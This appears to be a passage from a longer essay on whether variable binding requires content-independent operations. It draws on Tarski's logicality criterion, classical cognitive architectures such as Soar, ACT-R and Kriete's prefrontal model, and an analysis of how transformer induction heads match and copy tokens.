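In software verification, a program that tests values for equality can generally still count as data-independent. Lazić, Newcomb and Roscoe, in *On model checking data-independent systems with arrays without reset*, use a definition that goes back to Wolper. A program is data-independent with respect to a type if it only inputs, outputs and copies values of that type and tests whether two of them are equal. Communication protocols are often data-independent with respect to the messages they carry, since they can deliver a message without analysing it.

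For such a program, only the number of possible values matters. Replacing the values one-for-one with another set of the same size preserves which values are equal, so the program behaves in the same way. We can therefore represent any n values by the numbers 1 to n. Lazic and Nowak (2000), in *A unifying approach to data-independence*, proved that if both a system and its specification are data-independent, checking the system for all possible sets of values reduces to checking finitely many finite cases. They also treated data independence as a form of parametricity, extended to allow equality tests.

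*A type reduction theory for systems with replicated components* (2012) contains a stricter and a looser version of the idea. The informal explanation rules out any operation on the values that could influence the course of the program, which includes comparisons. The formal definition allows tests of equality and inequality but prohibits constants, so a program may test whether two messages are the same, but not whether a message is "attack". Checking for "attack" singles out a particular content, so renaming that message would change what the program does.

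A program can also treat names and bound values differently. The program `x = 5; y = 3; print x` prints 5. If we rename the variables p and q throughout, it still prints 5. But if we merge their names, we get `x = 5; x = 3; print x`, which prints 3. We can replace the bound values with anything, even if two of them become equal. If we replace both 5 and 3 with 7, the program prints 7, which is the original output after the same replacement. Using a variable in this program therefore depends on whether names are the same or different, but not on what the bound values are. Addresses are not always as interchangeable as these names. A program that steps from cell 14 to cell 15 is not data-independent with respect to its addresses, because it applies a function to them when it adds one.

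### What counts as logical

In *What are Logical Notions?*, a 1966 lecture published in 1986, Tarski proposed a criterion much like the renaming test. A notion is logical if every one-to-one transformation of the world onto itself leaves it unchanged. No individual is logical in this sense, because some transformation always maps it to a different one. As Halbach puts it in *Logical Constants and Unrestricted Quantification*, a logical operation behaves in the same way on all objects.

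Tarski found that only four relations between two individuals meet the criterion. A transformation can take any pair of different individuals to any other such pair, so a logical relation must hold either for all pairs of different individuals or for none. Likewise, it must relate either every individual to itself or none. This gives four relations: one that always holds, one that never holds, identity and difference. If we also allow transformations that merge individuals, a pair of different individuals can become an individual paired with itself, so the relation must hold for both kinds of pair or for neither. Only the relations that always hold or never hold meet this condition.

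The same reasoning applies to longer sequences. Three items can form five patterns of sameness and difference: AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB and ABC. If an operation gives a yes-or-no answer about three items and passes the renaming test, its answer can depend only on which of these patterns the items form.

In *Invariance and Logicality in Perspective*, Sher describes a notion as "blind to" the changes under which it is invariant. Sher's version of the criterion allows replacing individuals with those of a different domain, while Tarski's only rearranges the individuals of a single world. Under Sher's version, "x = y" passes and "x loves y" fails. In a language model, Tarski's version would correspond to exchanging familiar tokens, and Sher's to introducing new ones as well. The copying table with 50,000 entries would work under the exchanges but not with new tokens.

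We also have to decide what changes along with the individuals. Tarski points out that membership in a class counts as logical if classes are constructed from individuals, because each class then changes with its members, but not if classes are individuals that a transformation can rearrange freely. Testing a neural network involves a similar decision. If we swapped two tokens in the text and also swapped everything the network had learned about them, any network would pass the renaming test, because only the labels would have changed. The test is informative only if we rename the tokens and leave the network's weights unchanged.

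Logicians do not all accept this line. *Logicality and Invariance* (Bonnay) reports that they widely regard invariance under permutation (rearranging the individuals) as necessary for an operation to be logical, but that many object that it admits too much to be sufficient, including "there are infinitely many". In *Logic, Logics, and Logicism*, Feferman objects that the criterion assimilates logic to mathematics and does not explain what makes an operation the same across domains of different sizes. He instead requires invariance under homomorphisms, which can map different individuals to the same one. His main result connects a simple class of these invariant operations with first-order logic without equality. *Characterizing Invariance* (Woods) lists permutations, isomorphisms and strong homomorphisms among the rival choices, so logic has no single standard for deciding whether comparing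 two items is neutral about content.

### A scale of four steps

Tarski took the idea of invariance from geometry. Felix Klein had classified geometrical theories by the transformations that leave their notions unchanged. Moving a rigid body preserves the distances between its points. Enlarging a figure changes those distances but preserves their ratios, and bending it can turn a triangle into a circle. As one permits more transformations, fewer notions remain unchanged. At the opposite extreme, if one singles out four points and requires every transformation to keep them in place, the only transformation left is the one that changes nothing.

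Graded similarity lies between these extremes. Suppose the vectors for "cat", "dog" and "brick" are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and an operation returns the stored item that best matches a cue. If the cue is "cat" and the memory contains the other two, their matches are 0.8 and 0, so the operation returns "dog". Swapping the names "dog" and "brick" leaves the same two items in memory, so the operation still returns "dog", but the renamed output would be "brick". Retrieval by similarity therefore fails the renaming test, but it commutes with changes that preserve all the similarities, such as rotating the three vectors by the same angle.

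These cases suggest a scale with four steps:

| Step | What the operation does | Changes it commutes with | Example | Replacement test | Renaming test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ignores content | All replacements | Copying the first item | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | Uses only sameness and difference | All one-to-one replacements | Removing adjacent duplicates | Fail | Pass |
| 3 | Uses graded similarity | Those that preserve similarities | Finding the best match | Fail | Fail |
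| 4 | Treats particular contents in particular ways | At most those that respect the special treatment | Going from dogs to barking | Fail | Fail |

Only step 1 is content-independent under the replacement test, while steps 1 and 2 both are under the renaming test. Shea's definition can also include step 3, as in the game-playing system. Even the inference about Abe belongs to step 2, because it requires the same word, "sparrow", in both premises. "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a robin" imply nothing about whether Abe flies, but they would if we replaced "robin" with "sparrow". A strict ban on comparison would therefore exclude this inference, which is one of the clearest examples of reasoning by rule.

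An attention head's scores can fall on any step of the scale, depending on M, the trained matrix that combines its queries and keys. If M uses only information about position, the scores don't depend on content, as in a positional head. If M leaves token vectors unchanged, and these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, two occurrences of the same token have a match of 1 and different tokens have a match of 0. The scores then depend only on whether the tokens are the same. If the vector for "cat" points partly in the direction of the one for "dog", the same M produces scores that reflect degrees of similarity. If M links "in" with "keep", the scores depend on which specific tokens are compared.

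In practice, there is no sharp boundary between steps 2 and 3. A head that compares tokens in a 128-dimensional subspace can fit at most 128 vectors at right angles to one another, while the vocabulary may contain 50,000 tokens, so some different tokens must have nonzero match scores. An identical token can still have the highest score, and if its lead is large enough, the softmax gives the other tokens almost no weight. The head then behaves almost as if it were testing for sameness, although its scores still vary with similarity.

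## What do classical theories of variables require?

Classical theorists agree that thinking involves operations over variables, but some focus on what an operation does with a bound value and others on how a system stores and retrieves the value. Gallistel and King's is the only main account on which memory must not find items by their content, and two of the best-known classical architectures retrieve almost everything by content.

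### Rules that respond to form

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, define a classical theory by two claims. The first is that mental representations have parts, and that the meaning of the whole depends on what the parts mean and how they are arranged. The second is that mental processes respond to this structure. For example, a rule that takes any expression of the form P&Q and produces P will turn A&B into A, and (A or B or C)&(D or E or F) into (A or B or C), because both inputs have the same form.

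Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two simple machines that can infer A from A&B. One is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The other writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, it writes P. In the network, the node for A&B has no part that means A. Only its label has parts, and the network would run the same way with any other labels. The network needs another connection to infer C from C&D, and nothing in its design guarantees one. A network could therefore infer P from P&Q&R but not from P&Q. Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that real minds don't have gaps like this.

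The tape machine's operation depends on which symbols A and B are, but not on what they mean. Even replacing an expression with a synonym can change the course of a classical computation. Some classical rules also compare symbols, as in the inference about Abe. "A or B" and "not B" together imply A only if both contain the same B, so this rule is at step 2 of the scale.

According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, a classical system must explicitly represent its data, the expressions that it stores and transforms, but not its rules, which a designer can wire in. Its memory must also be distinct from its program. Adding tape to a Turing machine does not change how it computes, whereas adding units to a network changes the connections that do the computing. They consider an expandable memory necessary to explain why knowledge of a language covers an unlimited number of sentences, even though time and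 attention restrict how many people can handle.

The paper also lists an argument for connectionism from retrieval by content. People recognise a face or a word from among tens or even hundreds of thousands of alternatives, apparently without effort. A conventional computer that searched its memory item by item would be overwhelmed, so the argument concludes that people must store and retrieve knowledge differently. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply to the list as a whole, not to this argument separately. They say that each argument concerns either a feature that classical systems need not have or the way a system is physically built. On speed, they add that classical systems can run many symbolic processes in parallel. They also accept that a classical memory could consist of registers made from connectionist networks.

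If this reply works, retrieval by content is not evidence against a classical mind, but then retrieval by address can't be part of what makes a mind classical. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of a classical machine uses a tape, which has no addresses, and they say that classical models need not share the details of any particular computer.

### Operations that extend to new items

In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2001) focuses on how operations generalise. The clearest cases are functions that apply to everything in some class and give each input a different output, such as copying, f(x) = x, or adding "-ing" to a verb. Nobody can have memorised the outputs for new inputs, because each new input needs a new output. Yet English speakers have no trouble with "outgorbacheving" to describe what Yeltsin might have done to Gorbachev.

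Suppose the training examples are 1010 → 1010, 0100 → 0100, 1110 → 1110 and 0000 → 0000. People who are then asked about 1111 usually answer 1111. Marcus trained a network with one node per digit on inputs that all ended in 0. Given 1111, it generally answered 1110. That answer fits the examples, since their last digit was always 0. It also follows from how backpropagation, the standard method of training networks, changes the connections from an input node in proportion to the node's activity. If a node is always at 0, its connections don't change, and the network doesn't apply what it has learned about copying the other digits to that one.

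Unfamiliarity with the last node doesn't fully explain the failure. In another simulation, Marcus trained a network to invert all 16 patterns of four digits, turning each 1 into 0 and each 0 into 1, but to copy only those that ended in 0. It still couldn't copy 1111, even though inversion had given it practice with the last digit. A network trained on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily" likewise failed to continue "a blicket is a" with "blicket", even when the word had appeared earlier in "the bee sniffs the blicket".

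Infants seem to do better. Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of three-syllable "sentences", such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", then tested them with new syllables. Infants who had heard this ABA pattern paid attention longer to "wo fe fe" than to "wo fe wo", so they had noticed a pattern of sameness and difference that did not depend on particular syllables. The pattern survives any renaming that keeps different syllables different, but replacing "fe" with "wo" turns both test items into "wo wo wo". One of the best-known pieces of evidence for variables therefore involves comparing syllables.

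Marcus says that looking up an answer in a table does not count as an operation over variables. A table that pairs 1 with Adam, 2 with Eve, 3 with Cain and 4 with Abel has no entry for 5. His objection would also exclude the table that copies 50,000 tokens one by one. But he is objecting to memorising an operation's answers, so the objection doesn't apply to a system that looks up the bound value of x in memory and then performs a general operation on it.

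According to Marcus, a system that generalises freely must distinguish variables from their instances, represent relations between variables, bind an instance to a variable, apply operations to arbitrary instances, and learn relations from examples. The simplest model with all five properties has one input node connected to one output node. The nodes are the variables, their activity is the bound value, and a connection of strength 1 copies any number from input to output. This model has no addresses and does no matching, because it never has to search for a value. It is also very limited, since it's hard to see how single nodes could attach a suffix to a verb.

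### Keeping a value for later

The binding in such a network lasts only as long as its input. Marcus therefore proposes that the brain has registers, which hold a value until something replaces it. For example, someone who usually parks in lot L but parked in lot E this morning can find the car in the evening. A single experience is enough, despite the strong association between the car and lot L. A node that feeds back into itself could serve as a simple register, because with the right connection strength it stays on or off after its input has gone.

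In a computer, registers store values, and instructions such as "copy" and "compare" work on them. Marcus's hunch, as he calls it, is that the brain has a similar stock of instructions, each defined for all possible register values. Standard multilayer networks don't separate processing from memory.

Gallistel and King make stronger demands in *Memory and the Computational Brain*. Besides an address for each item, they require a symbolic memory that can be both read and written, according to Nagle and colleagues' summary. Storage must be separate from processing, each item must be isolated from the others, and information must come back unaltered. Gallistel and King also argue that connectionist networks are not flexible enough to provide such a memory, since activity circulating in a loop of neurons doesn't last long.

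### Symbols as a means of access

Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, saw symbols chiefly as a way to access other things. In *Physical Symbol Systems* (1980), he wrote that the most fundamental contribution of computer science and artificial intelligence to the study of the mind was the idea of a physical system that has and manipulates symbols. He considered it a hypothesis that human symbols are of this kind.

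In a passage quoted in *Lecture 2 Quotes*, a Rutgers University course handout, Newell and Herbert Simon explained what makes something a symbol. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. Formal logic had treated its data as inert strings, but according to Newell and Simon, designation emerged in 1956 with list processing, a style of programming in which one stored item can lead to another elsewhere in memory. Random-access memory gave a designating symbol a clear physical form, the address.

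This definition requires only that having the expression gives the system access to the object. An address meets this requirement, and so does a label if the system can find the object by matching the label.

### Rules that find their data by matching

Newell's research group also developed Soar, a program intended to model cognition across a wide range of tasks. As *Score* (2023) describes it, Soar keeps if-then rules in long-term memory and information about the current situation in working memory. In each cycle, it checks the rules' conditions against the contents of working memory, as *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) also describes. All the rules that apply then fire in parallel. They can add information to working memory and suggest operators, which are possible next steps. Soar chooses one of these operators, and only an operator can change what is already in working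 memory.

The conditions can contain variables. Take the rule "if x is a parent of y, and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z". If working memory contains "Ann is a parent of Bob" and "Bob is a parent of Cal", the match sets x to Ann, y to Bob and z to Cal, and the rule adds that Ann is a grandparent of Cal. If Bob is also a parent of Dee, the rule fires twice, once with z as Cal and once with z as Dee. Soar programmers call these multiple instantiations, and *NL2GenSym* (2025) lists handling them as a Soar programming topic.

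Here y has no cell of its own. It gets its value from the match and keeps it only for that firing of the rule. To set y, the system has to check that the child in one fact is the same person as the parent in another. The rule still works if we rename Bob throughout. It doesn't fire on "Ann is a parent of Bob" and "Cal is a parent of Dee", but it does if we replace Cal with Bob. So it passes the renaming test for people but fails the replacement test. The rule also depends on the name of the relation, since renaming "parent" in working memory but not in the rule would stop it from firing.

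ACT-R, the other major architecture of this kind, has a similar structure to Soar's. Its main goal is to model human behaviour, while Soar's is to produce general AI agents, according to Laird's *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022). ACT-R stores facts as small bundles called chunks, and its rules can access only the chunks in a few temporary stores called buffers. To use another fact, a rule requests a chunk that fits a description. If several chunks fit, the system chooses among them by activation level, according to *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (2017).

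A rule for adding x and y, for example, might request an addition fact that contains their bound values. If these are 3 and 4, the request should return a chunk with the sum 7. The same rule works for 5 and 2, although it retrieves a different chunk. O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues add in *How Limited Systematicity Emerges* that ACT-R can also retrieve a chunk that matches only partly, based on similarity in meaning. ACT-R can thus combine a rule that treats all numbers alike with a memory that belongs to step 3 of the scale.

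Fodor and Pylyshyn can't object that Soar and ACT-R run on ordinary computers, which use addresses to carry out every match, because they insist that how a system is built doesn't determine its cognitive architecture. If a classical mind can run on a network of neurons, an architecture that works by matching can run on a machine with addresses. They also explicitly accept classical rule systems in which continuously varying quantities determine which rule fires, and their examples include production systems, the class of programs Soar belongs to. If variables required addresses at the cognitive level, the rules of Soar and ACT-R would not contain real variables.

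### Learning to use addresses

Kriete and colleagues' prefrontal model comes closer to Gallistel and King's picture. It stores words in "stripes", modelled on patches of neurons in the prefrontal cortex. Gates in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, control when a stripe takes in information and when it passes that information on.

Gating can already separate a word from its role. In O'Reilly and colleagues' examples, "Max hit" and "Max was hit", the presence or absence of "was" determines whether Max goes into the stripe for the agent or the one for the patient, and the same would apply to any other name. However, a stripe still has to learn to represent every word it might hold, and the parts of the brain that use the stripe must learn to decode those words.

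Kriete and colleagues solve this with indirection. Suppose the model is reading "Bob ate steak" and receives "ate", marked as the verb. It stores the word in one of a shared set of stripes and stores that stripe's location in a separate stripe for verbs. When asked for the verb, it reads the location, opens the gate of the stripe at that location and returns "ate". The verb stripe therefore has to learn only locations, not words.

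They compared four networks on sentences with three roles and ten possible words for each role. They trained each network on 200 of the 1,000 possible sentences until it was at least 95 percent correct on those, then ran three tests with new sentences.

| Network | New combinations of familiar words and roles | Words that never appeared together in training | Words never used as patient in training |
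|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network, without stripes | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Stripes that store words | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Stripes with gated output | Good | Good | Poor |
| Stripes with indirection | Good | Good | Good |

The network with indirection was also larger, with nine stripes for roles and fifteen for words. But extra stripes of the ordinary kind would not have given the other networks any experience of the missing words as patients. The comparison is good evidence that indirection can help a learning system apply an operation to new values, though it doesn't show that indirection is the only way. Kriete and colleagues acknowledge that fixed mathematical binding operations, which don't depend on experience, avoid many of the same problems, but they see little anatomical evidence for such operations in the brain.

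Their model is more limited than a general-purpose computer. It can only point to locations it has used before, and those locations can only hold information it has learned to represent. It cannot nest pointers to arbitrary depth. The researchers also supplied the role of each word and fixed in advance which pointer stood for which stripe. They suggest that such limits may resemble those of human thought.

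### Could a jay manage without addresses?

Nagle and colleagues doubt that animals need addressable memory at all. In the laboratory, scrub jays that have hidden food in distinctive trays can later choose the right trays to dig in. Nagle and colleagues modelled this with a version of Kohonen's matrix memory that returned the value of the food in a tray when given the tray's features. The model chose appropriate trays.

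They also question whether memory should return information unaltered. They note that memories are malleable and argue that priming and misremembering have evolutionary value. An associative memory can also respond usefully to an imprecise cue, because similar patterns blend. They think a memory that kept every symbol separate would be neither efficient nor useful.

The model shows that an associative memory can support one kind of choice. But setting a course between any two caches, as in Gallistel's argument, requires more than remembering how good a tray is. The model also left out a case that bears on variables, in which jays learn after hiding food that it perishes, and then avoid it. Nagle and colleagues were still extending the model to cover such changes of belief.

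To replace a value in a memory of this type, the system has to subtract the old association before adding the new one. Without this subtraction, if a key of length 1 in Kohonen's matrix already returns 5, storing 8 under the same key makes it return 13. An associative memory therefore needs some way to erase or override what it has stored, although this doesn't make addresses necessary.

### Six requirements

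Taken together, these theories ask for six things:

1. The same operation works for every bound value. Fodor and Pylyshyn require this of rules such as the one from P&Q to P, Marcus of operations such as copying, and Gallistel of the circuit that sets a course between caches.
2. A variable's name is distinct from its bound value. Marcus asks for a distinction between variables and instances, Gallistel and King for addresses that are separate from contents, and Newell for symbols that designate something else.
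3. A variable can be reassigned. Gallistel and King require a memory that can be rewritten, and Marcus proposes registers that update quickly.
4. Storage is separate from use. Gallistel and King separate memory from processing, Fodor and Pylyshyn separate it from the program, and Marcus separates registers from instructions.
5. The system is capable of indirection. Gallistel asks for this explicitly, and Newell's symbols provide access to structures stored elsewhere. Fodor and Pylyshyn do not list it, nor does Marcus, while Kriete and colleagues use it as a means of meeting the first requirement.
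6. Two variables can hold the same value. None of these theorists lists this separately, but it follows from Marcus's demand that addition work for any two numbers, which includes 3 and 3. Kriete and colleagues' 1,000 sentences also include those with the same word in all three roles.

### Which lookups do they rule out?

Suppose a memory stores pairs, each with a name and the value bound to it, and finds a pair by comparing a cue with the names. As in the two-key example, changing a value doesn't affect the lookup, so the same operation can follow whatever the value is. The names are distinct from the values, and the procedure for comparing the cue with the names can stay the same as new pairs are added. A name can be reassigned if the memory erases the old pair or retrieves the latest one.

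Indirection works too, although a bound value then becomes a cue. If w is bound to j and j is bound to k, looking up w returns j, which is the cue for the next lookup. The memory compares j with names, so it can retrieve k without using k in the match.

The tensor product, a binding method that Marcus takes from Smolensky, shows how two variables can share a value. In Marcus's example, the vector for "agent" is (0, 1, 1) and the one for "John" is (1, 1, 0). Multiplying every number in one by every number in the other binds them, as in Kohonen's matrix. Let "patient" be (1, 0, 0), and bind it to John as well. The sum of the two bindings is

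1 1 1
1 1 1
0 0 0

Querying this matrix with "agent" returns (2, 2, 0), twice the vector for John, and querying it with "patient" returns (1, 1, 0), the vector itself. Each name retrieves John separately, even though both retrievals work by matching.

Matching on the bound value fails several of the requirements. As with an unlabelled row in the Neural Turing Machine, the system must already know the value of x to find it. A cue that resembles 5 stops working when x changes to 8. If x and y both hold 5, the cue can't tell them apart. Searching by value can still be useful for other tasks, such as answering "who loves Mary?", an example from O'Reilly and colleagues in which the system starts with Mary and finds the person in another role. But this is different from using a variable's name to find its value.

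Only Gallistel and King's demand for addresses, taken literally, rules out matching on names as well. But their reasons for it require only that each item be isolated from the others and come back unaltered, and a matching memory can come close to this if its names are distinct and its comparison is sharp. In the earlier example with two similar keys, attention returned 4.96 instead of 5. A later step can correct this by rounding if the only possible values are whole numbers, but if the value is a distance to a cache, that step can't tell that 4.96 is wrong, and the error enters every calculation that uses it.

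## In an induction circuit, which steps depend on content?

Given only the token "N", the language model GPT-2 is likely to continue with "athan" or "ancy". Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it gives "athan" a much higher probability. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) uses this example to illustrate induction. Here "N" is A and "athan" is B, and the circuit has to find B using only A.

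A single attention head can't do this. It scores a position by comparing the residual stream there with the stream at the current position. At first, the stream at "athan" contains nothing about the "N" before it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that B (here "athan") and the second A (the later "N") initially have no information in common.

Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by making each position's key a learned mixture of its own key and the preceding position's. During training, models with more than one layer suddenly get better at using earlier text as they form induction heads. An ordinary one-layer model never goes through this change, but one with mixed keys did.

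In an ordinary transformer, an induction circuit needs two heads in different layers, the previous-token head and the induction head. The induction head has a matching step, which compares the current token with the previous-token head's records to determine where to attend, and a copying step, which passes on the token found there.

### Recording the previous token

The previous-token head attends by position. When sines and cosines encode position, moving one position forward rotates each sine-cosine pair by a fixed angle. Elhage and colleagues point out that the head can therefore attend at any fixed distance, such as one position back, if its matrix M includes the right rotation.

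Wang, E and colleagues (2024) prove in *How Transformers Get Rich* that this head's attention need not depend on the tokens at all. In their construction, the first head's query and key matrices contain only zeros, and the head relies on a penalty that grows with distance. The circuit's error shrinks exponentially as the penalty gets steeper, and the bound on that error does not depend on the length of the text.

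Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, describe the same head as an associative memory like Kohonen's. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the position vectors, the memory pairs each position with the one before it:

M = p₂p₁ᵀ + p₃p₂ᵀ + p₄p₃ᵀ + …

The sum has a term for every position and no terms for tokens, but a head that ignores tokens may still treat some positions differently from others. In a small model that Bietti and colleagues trained, this memory learned the first 64 positions much faster than the later ones, probably because a repeated token usually first appears early in the text.

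The head copies the identity of the preceding token into different directions of the stream from those that hold the current token. At the position of B, the stream then contains both "this is B" and "A came before". If we replace A with X, the recorded predecessor changes to X, even if X also occurs elsewhere in the text. Recording the preceding token therefore commutes with every replacement and belongs to step 1 of the scale, where operations don't depend on content.

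Trained heads come close to this ideal. In Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model, the head attends mostly to the previous token, but a little to the current one and the one two places back. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a replication published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, measured how much such deviations matter. Removing the previous-token head from a two-layer model made its predictions worse. Putting the head back with its attention fixed on the previous token, whatever the text, reversed 99 percent of that decline.

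### Matching the current token

The induction head takes its query from the current token and its keys from the records. Bietti and colleagues write this as another associative memory:

M = e_A r_Aᵀ + e_B r_Bᵀ + e_C r_Cᵀ + …

Here e_A is the vector for A as the current token, and r_A is the vector that records A as the previous one. If the vectors of different tokens are at right angles, the score is 1 when the current token matches the recorded one, and 0 otherwise. The score depends on the token before the attended position, not on the token at that position.

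We can use the text A B C D A to see the effect of changing the tokens. Each token has a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the place assigned to that token and 0 everywhere else, and we assume that a match scores 5.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | D | A |
| Recorded predecessor | none | A | B | C | D |
| Score from position 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.007 | 0.974 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

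The weight on B is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4), or about 0.97. If we rename every token to make the text P Q R S P, the scores and weights stay the same and the circuit predicts Q, so it passes the renaming test.

Changing C to A gives A B A D A. Both B and D follow an A, so two positions score 5, and each gets a weight of e⁵ / (2e⁵ + 3), or about 0.495. Making the same replacement in the original output instead would leave nearly all the weight on B. The matching step therefore fails the replacement test and belongs to step 2 of the scale, where operations use only sameness and difference.

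A merger disturbs the matching step only if it changes which records agree with the current token. If we replace B with D, the text becomes A D C D A. The head still gives position 2 a weight of 0.97, and the circuit predicts D, just as if we had replaced B with D in the original output. But if we replace B with A, the text becomes A A C D A. Positions 2 and 3 both have A as their predecessor, so the weight splits between the tokens there, A and C. Replacing B can change the match because B is both the token to retrieve and the recorded predecessor of C.

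The weight on a match also depends on the length of the text, whatever the tokens are. With 1,000 positions and one match, a match that scores 5 gets only 13 percent of the weight. To get back to 97 percent, it would have to score about 10.5.

Trained models don't always divide their attention equally when several positions match. Wang and colleagues give all earlier occurrences of a token the same score, and they note that some other formal definitions count only the latest one. In *Not induction heads created equal*, Saanum (2025) found that when a token has had several successors, some induction heads in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B favour the last one and others the first, while some also depend on what came before the token. Position and wider context can therefore decide between positions that match the token equally well.

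### Which tokens can the circuit match?

Whether the matching step works for all tokens depends on training. Bietti and colleagues trained two-layer models on sequences of characters that followed the letter statistics of Shakespeare, except after a few "trigger" characters. Within a sequence, each trigger was always followed by the same character, which was chosen anew for each sequence. For example, every a in one sequence might be followed by b, and every a in another by s. The triggers were the same in all sequences in one version of the task and varied between sequences in the other.

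The models predicted the characters after repeated triggers with over 99 percent accuracy when the triggers were fixed and 95 percent when they varied, compared with about 55 percent for a model with one layer. The induction head responded to any repeated character when the triggers varied during training, but only to the training triggers when they were fixed.

In the formula for M, the head trained on fixed triggers has terms only for those characters. It stops working if a trigger is swapped with an ordinary character, so it fails the renaming test and belongs to step 4 of the scale, where particular contents get particular treatment. It has the same architecture as the head that matches everything, and the two would look alike on a text with familiar triggers. The more general head still has a separate term for each of the 65 characters. It passes the renaming test because those terms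 cover every character, not because it has a single instruction to compare any two things.

The comparison is also slightly uneven when token vectors are not exactly at right angles. In a simplified model, Bietti and colleagues gave characters random vectors, usually of 128 numbers. Two such vectors of length 1 typically have a dot product of around 0.09 in size, instead of 0. Overlaps that large would make the weight on B in the example vary between about 0.96 and 0.98, depending on the tokens in the other positions. Strictly speaking, this is graded similarity (step 3 of the scale), but the effect is small.

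The replication by Scherlis tested how much of a trained induction head's attention comes from exact matching. Replacing the head's attention with exact matches, and with attention to the first token of the text where appropriate, undid about 65 percent of the damage from removing the head. Induction heads attend to the first token when they find no match. Adding matches of two tokens in a row, as in A B C … A B, undid another 10 percent.

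*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested hypotheses by replacing the activity they treat as irrelevant with activity from other texts. In a small model, a simple account much like the one above explained only 35 percent of the loss, a measure of prediction error, while a somewhat more general account explained 89 percent. The heads also used information that did not come through the previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues likewise corrected their original diagram after finding a software error. In the corrected version, two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

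This extra information need not make the matching step more dependent on particular tokens. Matching two tokens in a row still depends only on whether tokens are the same or different, so it passes the renaming test. Matching by similar meaning would fail the test, and the percentages don't show how much of the remainder works this way.

### Copying what it finds

The copying step applies one matrix, the value-output part C, to whatever the head attends to, but this alone doesn't make the step independent of content. Multiplying a one-hot vector by a matrix picks out one column, so a single matrix could turn B into B but D into E. The head that raised both "mind" and "bay" after attending to "keep" also used one matrix for all tokens. The copying step treats tokens alike only if training has given the matrix a regular structure.

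Elhage and colleagues checked this by combining C with the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores. The resulting table gives the effect of attending to any token on the score of every token in the vocabulary. In a perfect copier, each token would raise only its own score. With 50,000 tokens the table has 2.5 billion entries, so they summarised it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens that the table multiplies by a single number, the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is positive, the combination reinforces itself, as when plural words raise the scores of plural words.

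A random table would have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to be copying by this measure. In the two-layer model, all the induction heads scored very high, both for copying and for the matrix that does the matching. The researchers had chosen these heads because they read strongly from the previous-token head, but that did not guarantee high scores, since a strong connection could just as well have had negative eigenvalues.

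Positive eigenvalues are evidence of copying on average, not for each token. Elhage and colleagues warn that a table can have only positive eigenvalues even though some tokens lower their own scores. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, X and Y:

| | Change in X's score | Change in Y's score |
|---|---|---|
| After attending to X | +4 | −3 |
| After attending to Y | +2 | −1 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, but attending to Y makes the model more likely to predict X. Elhage and colleagues also looked at the table's diagonal, which contains each token's effect on its own score, and at how often a token raises its own score more than any other token's score. These measures also pointed to copying, although the researchers were not sure that any of them captures it fully. In somewhat larger models, they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words rather than whole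 tokens.

If the copying is perfect, it belongs to step 1 of the scale. Once the attention weights are fixed, replacing the attended token makes the same replacement in the output, even if it turns two different tokens into the same one. Bietti and colleagues also write the copying matrix as a sum with one term for each character, so it resembles the copying table with 50,000 entries.

Their experiments also show that copying can depend on which tokens a model had to copy during training. A model trained with characters that often follow the triggers in ordinary text was less accurate with unusual successors, while a model trained with all characters equally likely as successors did well with both common and unusual ones.

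### Looking up a position instead

Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2 also performs induction in another way. GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream, so a head can pass on the position of a token as well as its identity. In this version, the first head finds an earlier copy of the current token and writes the copy's position into the current token's residual stream. The induction head shifts this position forward by one and attends there.

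In the sequence A B C D A, the first head compares the last A with the earlier tokens, finds the A at position 1 and passes on that position. The induction head adds 1 to it, attends to position 2 and passes on B.

| | Recording the predecessor | Looking up a position |
|---|---|---|
| First head attends by | position | sameness of tokens |
| First head passes on | the previous token | the position of the earlier copy |
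| Induction head attends by | sameness of tokens | position |
| Induction head passes on | the token it finds | the token it finds |

Both routes compare tokens once, but in different heads. In GPT-2's version, the induction head uses location-based addressing, and its attention belongs to step 1 of the scale. The circuit as a whole still fails the replacement test, because the first head gets the position by comparing tokens. One can't tell whether a circuit depends on content by examining only the head that retrieves the answer.

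The routes can also behave differently when there are two matches. In A B A D A, suppose the first head attends equally to the A at position 1 and the A at position 3. It then passes on the average of their position vectors, which the induction head shifts to the average of the vectors for positions 2 and 4. With the original transformer's sine and cosine position vectors, that average matches position 3 better than it matches 2 or 4. A sine-cosine pair that turns by an angle ω per position contributes cos ω to the match with position 3, but only (1 + cos 2ω)/2 = cos² ω to the match with position 2 or 4. Since ω is never more than 1 radian, cos ω lies between 0 and 1 and its square is smaller. The circuit would therefore attend most to position 3 and favour A as the next token, even though A has never followed A in this text.

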